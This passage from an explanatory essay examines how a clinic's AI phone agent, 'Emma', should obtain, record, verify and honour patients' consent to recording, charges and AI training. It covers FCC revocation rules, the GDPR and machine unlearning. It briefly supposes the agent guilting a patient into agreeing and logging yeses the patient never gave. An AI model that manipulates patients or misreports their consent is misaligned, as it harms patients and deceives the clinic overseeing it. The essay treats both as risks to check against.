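Under the rule, independence depends on control and money, so software can qualify. Emma couldn't verify the consent it had just obtained, and neither could a second agent from Larkfield, because Larkfield wants the recordings. A separate supplier could do it if the clinic paid the same fee whether or not patients confirmed. The supplier should use a different speech recogniser from Emma's, since one with the same weaknesses may mishear the same words.

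Verification works well against misheard and invented answers but less well against persuasion. A customer who has been misled may sincerely tell the verifier that she wants the change. Under FCC rules since 2018, a material misrepresentation during the sales call therefore invalidates the later verification. If Emma makes a patient feel guilty, the patient could likewise tell a neutral verifier that she consents.

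A second call about every filling would be excessive. The clinic could instead have someone compare a random sample of logged yeses with the audio. If the reviewer checks 100 entries and finds no errors, the clinic can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would still contain no false entries about 5 per cent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If the clinic has logged 10,000 yeses, nearly 300 of those people may never have agreed.

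### A minimum record for the dental call

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, published *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025) about the Sharp lawsuit. It recommends that businesses switch off any feature that fills in "customer consented" automatically, capture consent separately from writing notes, and maintain an audit trail. For the dental call, a useful record would contain at least the following.

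| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | Name and date of birth as she gave them, number dialled, language used |
| Time | 4 March, 7.02 pm to 7.09 pm |
| System | Larkfield agent, model version 3.2, script version 14 |
| Agent's exact words | Audio and transcript of what it said on this call |
| Recording | Question asked; "That's fine"; logged as yes |
| Filling and $240 charge | Question asked; "Yes, go ahead"; logged as yes |
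| Training | Question asked; "Yes, I agree"; logged as yes |
| Failed comprehension checks | Said "the receptionists" would get the recording; agent explained again; second answer correct |
| Earlier refusals | None |
| Actions taken | Card charged $240 at 7.08 pm |
| Confirmation | Text listing all three answers, sent at 7.10 pm |
| Withdrawals | None |

The record must include the agent's exact words because they may differ from the script. The version numbers let the clinic find everyone who spoke to a faulty agent. If version 14 of the script omitted Larkfield's name, for example, the clinic needs to know whom to ask for consent again.

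The record should include every attempt at teach-back, in which the patient explains the request in her own words, because a patient who needed four attempts may have learnt the right phrase without understanding it. It should also include earlier refusals, since a patient who agrees after refusing twice may only have given up.

The confirmation text should list each of her answers and tell her how to change them, so that she can correct mistakes. If she doesn't reply, a doubtful yes still doesn't count as consent, because she may not have read the message.

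The clinic wants proof that she agreed to be recorded, but the agent shouldn't store audio until she agrees. The agent can start recording after she says yes, then say, "I'm recording now. Is that still all right?" If she refuses to be recorded, the clinic will have only a log entry that contains none of her conversation. It can still prove the booking by sending her the date and price and asking her to confirm them in writing before it charges her card.

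A clinic could also use the need for proof as an excuse to keep everything. The EDPB warns organisations against collecting more data than they need to demonstrate consent. The clinic should separate the exchanges about consent from the rest of the call, keep them only as long as necessary, and store them where Larkfield can't edit them.

### Changing her mind

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that lets people agree to marketing online at any hour but makes them phone a call centre in business hours to withdraw. This breaks the rule even though the call is free.

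If a patient can agree to the training by saying one sentence to Emma in the evening, she must be able to withdraw about as easily. The phone number in the clinic's script therefore can't lead to an office open only on weekday mornings. Emma could answer the calls, as long as it accepts the patient's decision without asking for a reason or trying to change her mind.

Patients may also change their minds partway through a conversation. James Bigham, a family doctor in Wisconsin, told Medscape Medical News that he places the recording device in view and pauses it if a patient doesn't want part of the conversation transcribed. On a phone call, the patient can't see a device, so the agent should tell her when it has stopped recording and ask before it starts again.

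Consent can also become out of date without anyone withdrawing it. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent to its AI scribe every year, and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. This takes more work than getting a single signature, but a patient who was happy to have a visit about a sore knee recorded may feel differently about recording a later conversation about her marriage.

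### When "stop calling me" counts

American rules for robocalls give callers more control over how people withdraw. In 2015, the FCC said that people could revoke consent in "any reasonable manner" and that callers couldn't limit them to a particular method. It reversed this in an order released in October 2026, which took effect on 25 November. As the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), a caller may now designate one of three methods as the only way to revoke consent:

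- an automated opt-out during the call, by voice or key press;
- a standard word such as "stop" or "cancel" in reply to a text;
- a website or phone number that the caller provides.

The caller must disclose its chosen method clearly and conspicuously in the call or text. It then doesn't have to process requests made in other ways. So whether a patient revokes her consent by telling Emma "stop calling me" depends on which method the clinic has designated.

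| What the clinic designated | Does "stop calling me" count under the order? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a method it didn't clearly disclose | Yes, because telling the caller is a reasonable way to revoke consent |
| A spoken opt-out during the call | Yes, if she says it in the way the clinic described |
| A key press during the call | Probably not, until she presses the key |
| A website, another phone number or a reply to a text | No, until she uses that method |

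According to the FCC's September draft of the order, businesses had complained that requests in people's own words were costly and slow to process, often because staff had to handle them by hand. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, accepted exclusive methods if they were "easy and automated" and clearly disclosed.

The businesses' complaint makes sense for a recorded message that can't understand replies, but not for an agent that can. If Emma can charge a card when someone says "Yes, go ahead," it can update a list when someone says "stop calling me." A clinic that accepts a spoken yes but makes a patient use a website to say no treats her unfairly, even if the order allows it. She has changed her mind and told the clinic so, which ends her consent on both the mental and the communicative view, yet the clinic could still treat it as effective.

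Ignoring her would also be legally risky. Separate do-not-call rules prohibit further sales calls to people who have asked a seller to stop. Federal trial courts also no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a patient could argue that the Act itself lets her revoke consent in any reasonable way. She could cite *Gager v. Dell* (2013), in which a federal appeals court held that people can revoke consent to robocalls because consent is ordinarily revocable.

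The order also affects how much a "stop" covers. If a patient says it in response to a marketing call, the clinic must stop all its marketing calls, but if she says it in response to an informational call, the clinic may treat it as applying only to that category of call. The FCC's reason is that someone tired of payment reminders may still want fraud alerts. In a survey cited by the American Bankers Association, 62 per cent of people worried that a rule ending all messages would harm them.

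This reasoning suits a key press, which doesn't show what the person wants to stop. "Stop calling me" is clearer, and ordinarily means all calls. Emma could ask once whether the patient still wants appointment reminders. If the patient hangs up without answering, the clinic should stop all calls, including reminders.

Before the October order, callers had up to ten business days to honour a request to stop calling, according to Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates*. The FCC is now asking whether to change that limit. Ten days is hard to justify for a clinic whose agent can update its call list before the call ends.

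### What a trained model keeps

In November 2026, Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faced a lawsuit over its use of Abridge, an AI tool that records patient conversations. The suit alleges that Abridge used recordings of children and their families to improve its products without proper consent (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes this. The plaintiffs want damages and an order to stop the hospital using the tool. If a model was trained on the recordings, neither remedy would undo that training.

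Withdrawing consent has the same limitation. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. If the dental patient withdraws her consent to the training, Larkfield must stop using her recording for it. Larkfield must also delete the recording unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Fisher Phillips recommends that businesses get verified deletion from the vendor and confirm it to the customer in writing.

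Removing her call from the model is harder. Training on the call slightly adjusts a great many numerical settings, and training on later calls adjusts the same settings again. No separate part of the model contains her call, so Larkfield can't simply delete it. It could retrain the model from the beginning without her recording, but few companies would do that for one patient.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that requires less computation in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the data into groups, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal groups, removing one patient's recording means retraining only one of the 20 models, or about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, which can make the system less accurate, and the developer has to divide the data before training begins. Other methods adjust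 a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the recording, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.

How much this matters to her depends on what the model can reveal. If nobody could use it to recover anything about her, leaving the model unchanged does her little harm. But deleting the original recording doesn't remove the risk that the model might output the name of her medication to a stranger. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

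A patient who never validly consented is in a stronger position than one who consented and then changed her mind, because the training was unlawful from the start. According to the EDPB's opinion, regulators may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. In the United States, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos, after alleging that it had misled them. A false log entry could therefore lead to Larkfield losing the model as well as one recording.

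The clinic's script tells the patient that she can change her mind later, which is true but incomplete. Emma should add: "Larkfield will wait thirty days before it uses the recording. After that, it can delete the recording, but it may not be able to remove what its software has learned from it." If Larkfield does wait thirty days, a patient who reads the confirmation text and rings back within that time can withdraw before Larkfield trains its software on her recording.
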